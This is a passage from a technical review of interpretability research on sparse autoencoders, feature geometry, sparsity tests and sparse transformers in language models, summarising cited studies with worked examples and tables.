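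These conditions are very restrictive. At most 2*m* directions in *m* dimensions can have pairwise cosines that are all zero or negative, so the theorem cannot cover a network with sixteen features per dimension, which is the ratio of atoms to dimensions in *Qwen-Scope*. The theorem also covers only one active feature at a time, whereas the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs use 50 or 100.

An SAE with the right directions can still output the wrong coefficients when several features are active. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have directions 120 degrees apart and coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with exactly these directions outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error is unavoidable, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out and no method can detect them. But the sparsest non-negative code for this activation is 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so a sparse solver would find the second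 feature, which the SAE's one-pass encoder misses.

A dictionary that minimises the loss is useful only if training can reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which training can get stuck. Suppose French texts lie at (1, 0) and legal texts at (0, 1), and an SAE has two latents but allows only one to be active for each text. In the stuck state, the first latent is active for both kinds of text and reconstructs both as (0.5, 0.5), while the second is dead. The squared error is 0.5 for each kind of text, or 1 in total.

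Small changes to the first latent's weights do not lower the total error. Devoting it entirely to French would not help either, because the error for French would fall to 0 but the error for legal text would rise to 1. The second latent is never active, so training never changes its weights. This happens even though the two features are exactly orthogonal and never occur together, so neither near-orthogonality nor extreme sparsity prevents the problem. Restarting dead latents can prevent it. When Tang and colleagues did this in an SAE for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, training reached a lower final loss.

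Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can have almost no reconstruction error without recovering any true direction. Their loss has no L1 penalty and allows more latents than features. With such a loss, for example, four ReLU latents, one in each direction along the two diagonals of a plane, can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but each French text at (1, 0) uses two latents instead of one. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem doesn't cover this solution, because it applies only to dictionaries of the same size whose codes are equally sparse.

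Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a different training rule recovers every feature when the data come from their statistical model. In that model, activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of the features, and there can be more features than dimensions. The rule adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent is active on only a few inputs without becoming permanently inactive. It uses neither an L1 penalty nor a TopK step.

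They then extended the rule and tested it on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The extended version matched the best methods in balancing sparsity against reconstruction error, and it learned more consistent latents across training runs than TopK did. These results show that the method is practical, but not that it recovers a language model's true features, since nobody has a list of those features to compare with.

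### A test with known directions

Researchers can get a list of the true directions by generating the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up 20 of them on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so both settings matched the data. They tested four SAE designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains on reconstructions at several scales at once.

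In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one input in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance of the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features.

The distribution of feature frequencies helps explain how the SAEs could miss so many directions and still reconstruct the data fairly well. Under this distribution, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Learning the rare features therefore reduces an SAE's loss very little. This is a serious weakness for interpretability, because a researcher may be looking for a rare feature.

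When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, each active on 0.625% of inputs, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. Differences in frequency cannot be the cause of this failure. The size of the dictionary can explain why the reconstruction was still fairly good. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the best one typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, as matching pursuit does, would explain over 80% of almost any vector, even if the directions were unrelated to the data.

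The test is hard because random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1. With 20 active features, the interference on a plain readout is about half the size of a typical coefficient. Even with the true directions, several dozen absent features would give higher readings than a typical active one. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions can be found, and the geometry was the same for all four designs, so difficulty alone does not explain the other failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

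Tang and colleagues ran an easier test. The data had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active on at most 1% of inputs, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine with some latent's readout vector was above 0.95. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka each recovered about 84–85% of the directions, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. For the ReLU SAE, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest match was only 0.21. TopK was the only design that did well both here and in the test with equally common features in 100 dimensions, where BatchTopK failed.

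Giving an SAE some of the true directions slightly improves its recovery of the others. Tang and colleagues added a penalty that ties some latents to known true directions, and recovery of the remaining features rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. For real networks, they replace the true directions with averages over labelled groups, such as all pictures of one kind of object, so someone has to choose the groups.

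Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Good scores on other common tests are also weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on language models, SAEs with directions held at or near random values scored almost as well on these tests as fully trained ones.

### Do independent runs agree?

Without a list of true features, researchers can still train two SAEs on the same data and compare their dictionaries. If the dictionaries differ, at least one is incomplete or wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since both runs could make the same mistake.

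Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random numbers used to set their initial weights. Different runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs recovered the most directions in the artificial tests, but on real activations they were less consistent across runs than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

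If a network has far more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could each find a different selection of true features. Barez and colleagues report that common features with a clear meaning tend to recur across runs, while rare or context-specific ones vary. This fits the results on artificial data, where SAEs mostly found the common features. But latents that differ between runs could also be arbitrary mixtures, and comparing runs cannot distinguish the two explanations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

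Song and colleagues (2025), cited in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), argue that TopK SAEs learn stable dictionaries. Song and colleagues pair up the atoms of two runs and measure the cosine between the atoms in each pair. Their disagreement with Paulo and Belrose may come partly from how they measure stability, because an average cosine of 0.8 can mean that most atoms match closely while a minority do not match at all.

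### Stable dictionaries and unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues add that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still represent the same activation differently, which a researcher comparing only the atoms would miss. In the made-up layer, one encoder could represent the French contract as French plus legal text and another as verse alone, and both would reconstruct it perfectly. They prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

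To rule it out, they use a weaker form of restricted isometry, which they call approximate restricted isometry. It applies only to groups of atoms that arise from the data. They take two random inputs, combine the sets of atoms active on each, and require the combined set to be nearly orthogonal.

They prove that if two SAEs both satisfy this condition and reconstruct the data accurately, they must have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof also requires the data to be varied enough. For any two atoms, some pairs of inputs must share only the first of them, and other pairs must have no atoms in common, with one input using the first atom and the other using the second. The coefficients must also vary over a continuous range.

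The theorem thus supports the idea that near-orthogonality makes a sparse code identifiable. It requires every pair of atoms to be nearly orthogonal, even pairs that are never active on the same input. This is because the two inputs are independent, so any two atoms end up together in some combined set. The condition is weaker than ordinary restricted isometry only for larger groups of atoms, most of which never occur in a combined set.

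Nelson and colleagues then turned the condition into a penalty. It is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of different atoms in a set, counting each pair twice, divided by the number of atoms. In their experiments *k* was 40, and they applied the penalty to the 80 atoms with the largest readings for each activation. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the penalty would be about 79/768, or 0.10.

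They compared four designs, each adding one change to the one before:

- a standard TopK SAE;
- AbsTopK, which keeps the *k* readings with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative;
- iSAE, which adds the penalty on overlap;
- iSAE-ME, which replaces the one-pass encoder with one that corrects its coefficients over five steps.

All four had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. Two datasets were artificial, one with independent random directions and one with clustered directions. The other two came from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The first number in each cell below is the overlap between the latents that two runs activate on the same input. It is calculated as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The second number is the average cosine between matched atoms.

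| Data | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.11 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.15 / 0.63 | 0.39 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.40 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.80 |
| DINOv2 | 0.52 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.86 | 0.59 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.81 |

On the artificial data, the full set of changes made the runs agree almost perfectly. Much of the improvement came from allowing negative coefficients, which is unsurprising because half of the artificial coefficients were negative. Most of the rest came from the five-step encoder, not the penalty. With random directions, the AbsTopK SAEs had nearly the same atoms in different runs but activated the same latents much less consistently. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes for these dictionaries with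 orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91, so the one-pass encoder was the main obstacle in this case.

Comparing AbsTopK with iSAE isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalty made no difference to the overlap of the codes for random directions, where the atoms were already about as close to orthogonal as random ones. It raised the overlap for clustered directions, although the paper's discussion describes a benefit only for the codes from matching pursuit. On real activations, the overlap rose from 0.52 to 0.59 for DINOv2 but fell from 0.63 to 0.53 for Pythia-160M.

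The penalty made the Pythia atoms more orthogonal, lowering their score from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the value for random directions. With matching pursuit, the overlap of the codes for Pythia then rose from 0.40 to 0.47. So the penalty seems to have improved the dictionary in a way that the one-pass encoder could not use. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models, yet its runs agreed less than those of any other design. Nelson and colleagues blame the training process, since the same encoder worked well on artificial data. Another possibility is that real activations are not exact sparse sums, in which case several codes might fit them about equally well.

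A dictionary that matches clustered directions must contain atoms that overlap. The iSAE-ME dictionaries, which reconstructed the clustered data best by far, had an overlap score of 0.23 despite the penalty. In the one-pass iSAE, the penalty lowered the score to 0.10 and slightly increased the reconstruction error. If a network's directions overlap, as those of related words did in the models of Wikipedia text, a penalty on overlap may make SAEs agree with one another while moving them away from the network's features.

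## Are the directions in trained networks nearly orthogonal, and their coefficients sparse?

A penalty on overlap moves an SAE away from a network's features only if the features' own directions overlap, so we need to know the angles between those directions in real networks. The cosines of these angles are easy to compute but hard to interpret, because even random directions in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal.

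Why the directions are nearly orthogonal doesn't matter for reading coefficients, because interference depends only on the cosines. But a small cosine does not show that training separated two features, or even that the directions represent features. Cosines well above those between random directions are more informative.

### Overlaps among tokens and atoms

We can read the directions in a language model's output layer straight from its weights. The layer has one vector for each token, and the model scores a possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with the final activation. Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) treated the tokens as features and computed the cosines between their vectors in four families of open models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. These models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most several thousand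 dimensions. Every token had a vector of nonzero length, and the mean squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in "strong superposition", meaning that they represent all the features, in overlapping directions.

Every token needs a vector, since the model must be able to output every token. Random vectors would also show the 1/*m* trend, because their mean squared cosine is exactly 1/*m*. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, this is 0.00130, and the minimum from the Welch argument is 0.00128, so we can't use the average to tell the best possible arrangement from a random one. Liu and colleagues found that the cosines of the most frequent features varied less than those of random vectors, as they would in a deliberate arrangement, but they made this comparison only for their toy models.

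Clusters can also be hard to detect from an average. Suppose each of 50,000 token vectors in 768 dimensions has a cosine of 0.5 with 50 others, and is otherwise placed at random. Those 50 add 50/50,000 × 0.25 = 0.00025 to the mean squared cosine, raising it from 0.00130 to 0.00155. This increase would be hard to see in Liu and colleagues' data, which they describe as quite noisy and did not fit a line to.

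They also have a less direct argument, from the way the prediction loss falls as models get wider. If interference causes the part of the loss that depends on width, that part should fall in proportion to the squared cosines, and so to 1/*m*. They fitted the losses on four text collections with the formula

L = *C*/*m*^α + constant,

using a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The alternative is that a model represents only its most common tokens, without overlap, and ignores the rest. In that case their toy model predicts an exponent of about 0, because token frequencies fall off roughly in inverse proportion to rank. The losses therefore fit superposition much better than this alternative. But wider models in these families are also deeper, and extra depth lowers the loss too. Liu and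 colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, and suggest that both may shrink at a similar rate.

The overlap score of 0.18 from the last section, for the AbsTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.048 between SAE atoms, compared with 0.036 for random atoms. Atoms that respond to the same activation are therefore close to orthogonal on average, but their squared cosines are about 1.8 times the random level. The score does not cover pairs of atoms that respond to different activations, and it describes the SAE's atoms, which may not be the network's features.

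### Orthogonal in which coordinates?

Angles also depend on the coordinates, and in some layers we can change the coordinates without changing what the network computes. In the made-up layer, replacing every activation (*x*, *y*) with (*x* − 0.75*y*, 1.25*y*) leaves French at (1, 0) but moves verse from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), which makes the two directions exactly orthogonal.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that the token vectors and final activations of any standard language model can be changed together without changing its predictions. If we multiply all the token vectors by an invertible matrix and all the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, every inner product between a token vector and an activation stays the same. Training depends only on the predictions, so it does not determine which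 inner product is the right one for comparing two token vectors.

In the argument for sparse codes, mutual coherence depends on the choice of coordinates, but the spark, the number of nonzero coefficients and the uniqueness of the sparsest code do not. These stay the same because an invertible matrix never turns a nonzero vector into zero. When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap remains in any coordinates. In the new coordinates, legal text moves from (0, 1) to (−0.75, 1.25), and its cosine with verse rises from 0.8 to 0.86.

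Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes every pair of "causally separable" concepts orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product. They represent a concept by the average difference between the vectors of paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" for male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

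To find such an inner product without listing every concept, they assume that the value of one concept in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is uncorrelated with the value of any separable concept. Learning that the word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products, and they use the simplest member,

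⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀ Cov(**γ**)⁻¹ **v**,

where Cov(**γ**) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This is the ordinary inner product after "whitening", which rescales the cloud of token vectors until it has the same spread in every direction. Whitening matters when the vectors vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, because those few directions otherwise dominate most inner products.

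Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, and most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as verb endings and language pairs. The ordinary inner product gave similar results in this model, with some errors, such as overlap between frequent⇒infrequent and many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings. Ordinary angles are sometimes meaningful even though the training objective does not determine them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to a tendency of gradient descent to find solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal.

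### Nonsense categories pass the same test

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly orthogonal. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any made-up categories would have the predicted geometry. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but whitened vectors in thousands of dimensions are still nearly orthogonal by default.

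The post supports this with three controls, using the published code of a follow-up paper on categories such as "mammal" and "animal". One control used nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Another used emotions. Words for joy should lie on the negative side of the "sadness" direction, but they clustered around zero. The third replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. All three showed about the same orthogonality as the real categories. So near-orthogonality under this inner product is not evidence that a model uses a concept, and whitening can hide a real opposition such as that between joy and sadness.

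The blocks of related concepts in LLaMA-2 are harder to explain by chance, since random directions would not form blocks. But the word lists might explain part of the pattern. Suppose the vectors are random and two concepts share their starting words, as French⇒German and French⇒Spanish may. Their directions are then averages of **g** − **f** and **s** − **f**, with the same French vectors **f** in both. Their cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though the model has learned nothing. Concepts with no language in common would have a cosine near 0. This matches the pattern Park and colleagues report, in which English⇒French overlaps with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but is nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish. How much of the overlap comes from the lists depends on how many words they share. Random token vectors with the same lists would provide a baseline.

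Park and colleagues also changed the model's predictions by adding concept directions to its final activation. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male⇒female direction made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Adding this direction did not change the odds of "King" against "king". This shows that the direction can be used to control the model's output, but it adds little to the evidence on angles. The model's log odds for two words are the inner product of the activation with the difference between the word vectors. Adding a concept direction therefore changes the log odds by the causal inner product of that direction with the difference, which is almost the same quantity as before.

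The method covers only the last step of the model, and Park and colleagues leave the activations of intermediate layers to future work. The method also requires concepts that a single token can switch. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as a counterexample, because no single token in "The earth is flat" makes the sentence untrue.

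### Days of the week on a circle

Some related concepts are far from orthogonal in intermediate layers too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers found the circles automatically, using SAEs to search for multidimensional features that do not split into separate one-dimensional parts. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calculations with days and months, such as finding the day two days after Monday. Other researchers have reported helices for numbers and map-like arrangements for places.

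A circle could conflict with the standard model in two ways. If the network stores the day as a continuous position on a circle, it needs two coefficients, the sine and cosine of an angle, and both are nonzero for almost every position. The feature would then be two-dimensional and its coefficients dense. Alternatively, each day could be a separate feature with a single nonzero coefficient, and the seven directions could be arranged in a ring. The coefficients would then be sparse, but the directions for neighboring days would be only about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62. Correlations can produce such a ring from one-dimensional features, as they did for the months in the toy models of Prieto and colleagues, so we can't tell from the shape alone which account is right.

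In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL store the day of the week as a continuous position. They averaged the activations for each day over many prompts, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an early activation along it in equal steps. If the position were continuous, later activations and predictions should have changed steadily. Instead, they changed little near each day and quickly in between. When the researchers also made small changes in other directions, they found seven regions of low sensitivity extending outwards from the center like spokes.

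Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Monday evening, for example, might lie between Monday and Tuesday, and the 2024 paper had found that times of day do shift the activation towards the neighboring day. They confirmed the shift but measured it at no more than 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Uncertainty about the day mostly moved the activation along a spoke, as a smaller coefficient would, rather than around the ring. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations for weekdays formed seven clusters with little between them.

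The time of day had a separate direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays. The intervention is better evidence of this separation than the angle, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically makes an angle of 88.7 degrees with any given plane. Moving the activation around the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it along the part of the time-of-day shift that lay outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. A random direction at right angles to the ring served as a control for the size of the change.

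These results favor seven sparse features in overlapping directions over one continuous feature. The weekdays therefore fit the standard model better, but their directions are still not nearly orthogonal, since neighboring days have cosines of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 within the plane. The result may not extend to continuous quantities, such as the time of day. An SAE can approximate a continuous curve only by placing many atoms along it, and its sparse coefficients would then make one continuous feature look like many separate ones.

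### Testing for sparsity

Sparsity also needs a baseline, because a search for sparse codes returns sparse codes for any data. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, therefore asked whether activations have sparser codes than other data of the same dimension. They divided the sum of the coefficients by the largest coefficient, because counting nonzero coefficients did not work well when the search added many tiny ones. For the French poem, with coefficients of 2 and 1, this gives 3/2 = 1.5, while two equally strong features would give 2. Their preferred measure, the normalized loss, also increases with whatever the code fails to reconstruct.

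They first tested the measure on artificial data with 1,024 known features in 256 dimensions. It tracked the true sparsity up to a value of about 20, then levelled off. It also distinguished the sparse data from three controls: a Gaussian cloud, a cloud with much heavier tails, and points at the corners of a high-dimensional cube.

Deng and colleagues found that language models' token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, scored as much sparser than a Gaussian cloud in every model they tested, including GPT-2, small versions of BERT and models trained on children's stories. The sparse codes explained over 90% of the embeddings' variance. Larger embeddings used more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the dimension. The researchers tested later layers only in the BERT models, where every layer scored as sparse and the first and last layers were the sparsest.

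Sparse codes might be useful for separating the senses of a word. In GPT-2, the nearest neighbors of "season" include "summer", "episode" and "playoff", which mix several senses. Of the three strongest atoms in the sparse code for "season", one responds to words about television and radio shows, another to the seasons of the year, and the third to lengths of time.

This is direct evidence that the activations have structure that a sparse code can exploit, but the controls don't rule out other explanations. The Gaussian cloud had the same spread in every direction. If real activations vary mostly along a few directions, a few atoms could represent them well without any sparse features. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations would test for this. Data in many tight clusters would also score as sparse, with one atom per cluster, like the lookup table in the argument about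 description length. The score estimates the number of active features only if the activations are sparse sums. Since it levels off at about 20 in the main test, it can't be used to confirm that an activation has the 50 or 100 active features that SAEs of recent models allow.

### What the sparse sum leaves out

If activations were sparse sums plus random noise, the part an SAE fails to reconstruct should look random. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested this on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using an SAE with 50,000 latents. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size, in line with earlier work.

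Claflin then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its coefficients. Adding this prediction to the reconstruction reduced the error by about 23%, and the disturbance to the network's predictions fell from 3.0 to 2.1 times that of random errors. Claflin argues that networks store features and also information about how they combine, such as "surprise" meaning something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", and that a weighted sum can't express this information.

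But 95.5% of the correction was linear, meaning that it used only weighted sums of the coefficients. The other 4.5%, equivalent to about 1% of the SAE's error, came from the part for combinations of features. An SAE's decoder is itself a weighted sum of atoms, so a linear correction based on the same coefficients amounts to using different atoms. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing atoms that were not the best ones for those coefficients. The comparison also limited the SAE to 250 latents per activation, which may have increased the error left to correct.

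An imperfect encoder can leave a predictable error even on a perfectly sparse sum. The French poem was an exact sum of two features and the atoms were correct, but the one-pass encoder misread it, and the error could be calculated exactly from the encoder's two readings and the directions. So a predictable error is a sign that the SAE has missed something, but it does not show that the network's features combine nonlinearly.

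### Features that do not form one dictionary

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption to justify methods such as linear probes and SAEs. A probe works if an inner product can read its target feature. An SAE also requires all the features, multiplied by their coefficients, to add up to the activation, which does not follow from the first condition.

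Interpretability researchers illustrate the gap with a thought experiment in which a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute, such as size or furriness. The direction for "elephant" is a combination of the 50 attributes, and the directions for two animals typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Some parts of the network use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attributes, such as to connect furry animals with allergies.

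Both sets of features are real in the sense that the network computes with them, and an inner product can read either. But each set already accounts for the whole activation:

**h** = Σ (animal coefficient × animal direction) = Σ (attribute coefficient × attribute direction).

If a dictionary contained all 1,050 directions, the sum of the directions multiplied by their true coefficients would be 2**h**. Halving every coefficient brings the sum back to **h**, but then no coefficient has the value that the network reads. A part of the network that reads only "size" would seem to depend half on size and half on 1,000 separate animals.

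This activation is sparse when described by animal, since only one animal is present at a time, but dense when described by attribute, since nearly all 50 attributes apply to that animal. A search for sparse codes would choose the animals and leave out size, even if the network uses the same size direction for houses and economies. A researcher tracing how the network compares sizes would then find a thousand small connections instead of one.

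One reply is that the attributes are the only basic features, and an animal is a set of attributes that usually occur together. If the model also has to represent a tiny pink elephant without a trunk, it needs a direction for "elephant" that does not depend on the attributes, and an ordinary dictionary of animals and attributes would then work. The counterargument is that the model can add "tiny" to "elephant" even in the original scheme, with some interference, and that parts of the network may read "elephant" directly however its direction is built. Those parts would be hard to recognize using a dictionary of attributes alone, just as they are hard to recognize from individual neurons when features lie in other directions. Choosing between the two descriptions would require examining which directions later weights read, and this cannot be determined from the activations alone.

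## Does training a network to be sparse make its neurons easier to interpret?

An SAE describes an already trained network, so researchers can't be sure whether a latent reflects something in the network or is an artifact of the SAE. The alternative is to make the network itself sparse, so that its neurons are the candidate features and researchers don't have to search for them.

A network has sparse activations if few of its neurons are active on any one input, and sparse weights if each neuron connects to few others. A layer can have one without the other. If every neuron uses all the incoming numbers but the layer sets the outputs of all but eight neurons to zero, the activations are sparse and the weights are dense. A neuron that uses only two incoming numbers has sparse weights, but it may be active on almost every text.

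Sparse features alone do not make neurons interpretable. In toy models with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer. When each feature was present on at most 4% of inputs, each one corresponded to its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so every neuron helped to represent four features. A network limited to one active neuron at a time could not use this code. Researchers who build sparse networks hope that neurons will specialize if they cannot work in combinations.

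### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this in a small language model with five layers and dense weights. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The MLP computes a value for every neuron, applies a ReLU and keeps only the *K* largest results. A TopK SAE does the same, but here the step is part of the network as it learns to predict text.

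They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings of *K*, including no limit. The main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight can be active on each token. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, so each layer has 32 neurons per dimension.

To score a model, the researchers drew 100 neurons at random. For each one, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used only that description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new contexts, half of which activated it. The score is the average accuracy over the 100 neurons, and random guessing would give 0.5.

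| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The descriptions led to about three mistakes in 20 for the sparse model and about eight in 20 for the dense model with the same loss. Extra width alone cannot explain the difference, since the dense model of equal width scored 0.667. But Korznikov and colleagues report no score for a narrow sparse model, so we can't tell whether sparsity would help without the extra width.

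The score shows that short descriptions predict when these neurons are active much better than they do for dense neurons. It does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a description can list two, or that each concept has one neuron. The average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand, so ten random contexts where it is inactive will rarely contain its concept. A neuron that responded to only a tenth of all loud noises could therefore get a perfect score with the description "loud noises". The test also favors neurons that switch on rarely and clearly, and the limit produces such neurons.

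The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs, one to the moral at the end of a story, and one to loud sounds. Weaker activations were not always as clear. One neuron responds to the colon or dash before something surprising, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but is also weakly active on the "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

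Small groups of neurons could account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability, and with only those 11 switched off, the probability fell to about a fifth. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed to reach 95% was 12, though for one prompt 50 were not enough. For some prompts, the group was sufficient but hardly necessary. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but switching them off left 90% of the probability, so other neurons must support the same prediction. The study gives no comparable figures for dense models, and because at most eight neurons per layer can be active, few could contribute to any prediction.

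### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test where polysemantic neurons come from. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse middle layer, which has 8,192, and measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was on. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one dense neuron. The four strongest influences on one of the dense neurons had to do with parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

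The weights are also consistent with a dense neuron being a mixture of sparse ones. If it is, its weight vectors should resemble a weighted average of theirs. The cosine between the two was about 0.60, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. So compressing a wide sparse layer produces polysemantic neurons of the kind found in ordinary models. This does not show that ordinary models are compressed versions of wide sparse ones, because the researchers supplied the sparse layer for the dense one to copy.

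The same layer has a list of known directions, which ordinary language models lack. Its output is a sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron, with non-negative coefficients, which is exactly the form an SAE assumes. The researchers trained an SAE with the right number of latents and the right limit on how many could be active, then compared each neuron's output vector with the SAE's closest atom. The average cosine was only 0.465. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was far from recovering the neurons.

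A transcoder did better, with an average cosine of 0.709. It has the same structure as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it has to imitate the computation and not just compress the result. The transcoder also did better with other limits and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. An SAE can therefore miss the correct answer for sparse sums of real text features, even when its assumptions hold.

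### A sparse residual stream

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, apply the limit to the residual stream instead. In all but the last two layers, their models keep only the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. The weights are again dense. The training data, about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages, is far more varied than children's stories.

To measure how specialized each coordinate is, the researchers computed the entropy of its activity across the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy was 6–7 in the sparse layers, compared with about 9.4 in the first layers of the dense models and 8–9 near the end. If these values use natural logarithms, an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to equal activity on about 12,000 tokens, and 6.5 to equal activity on about 670.

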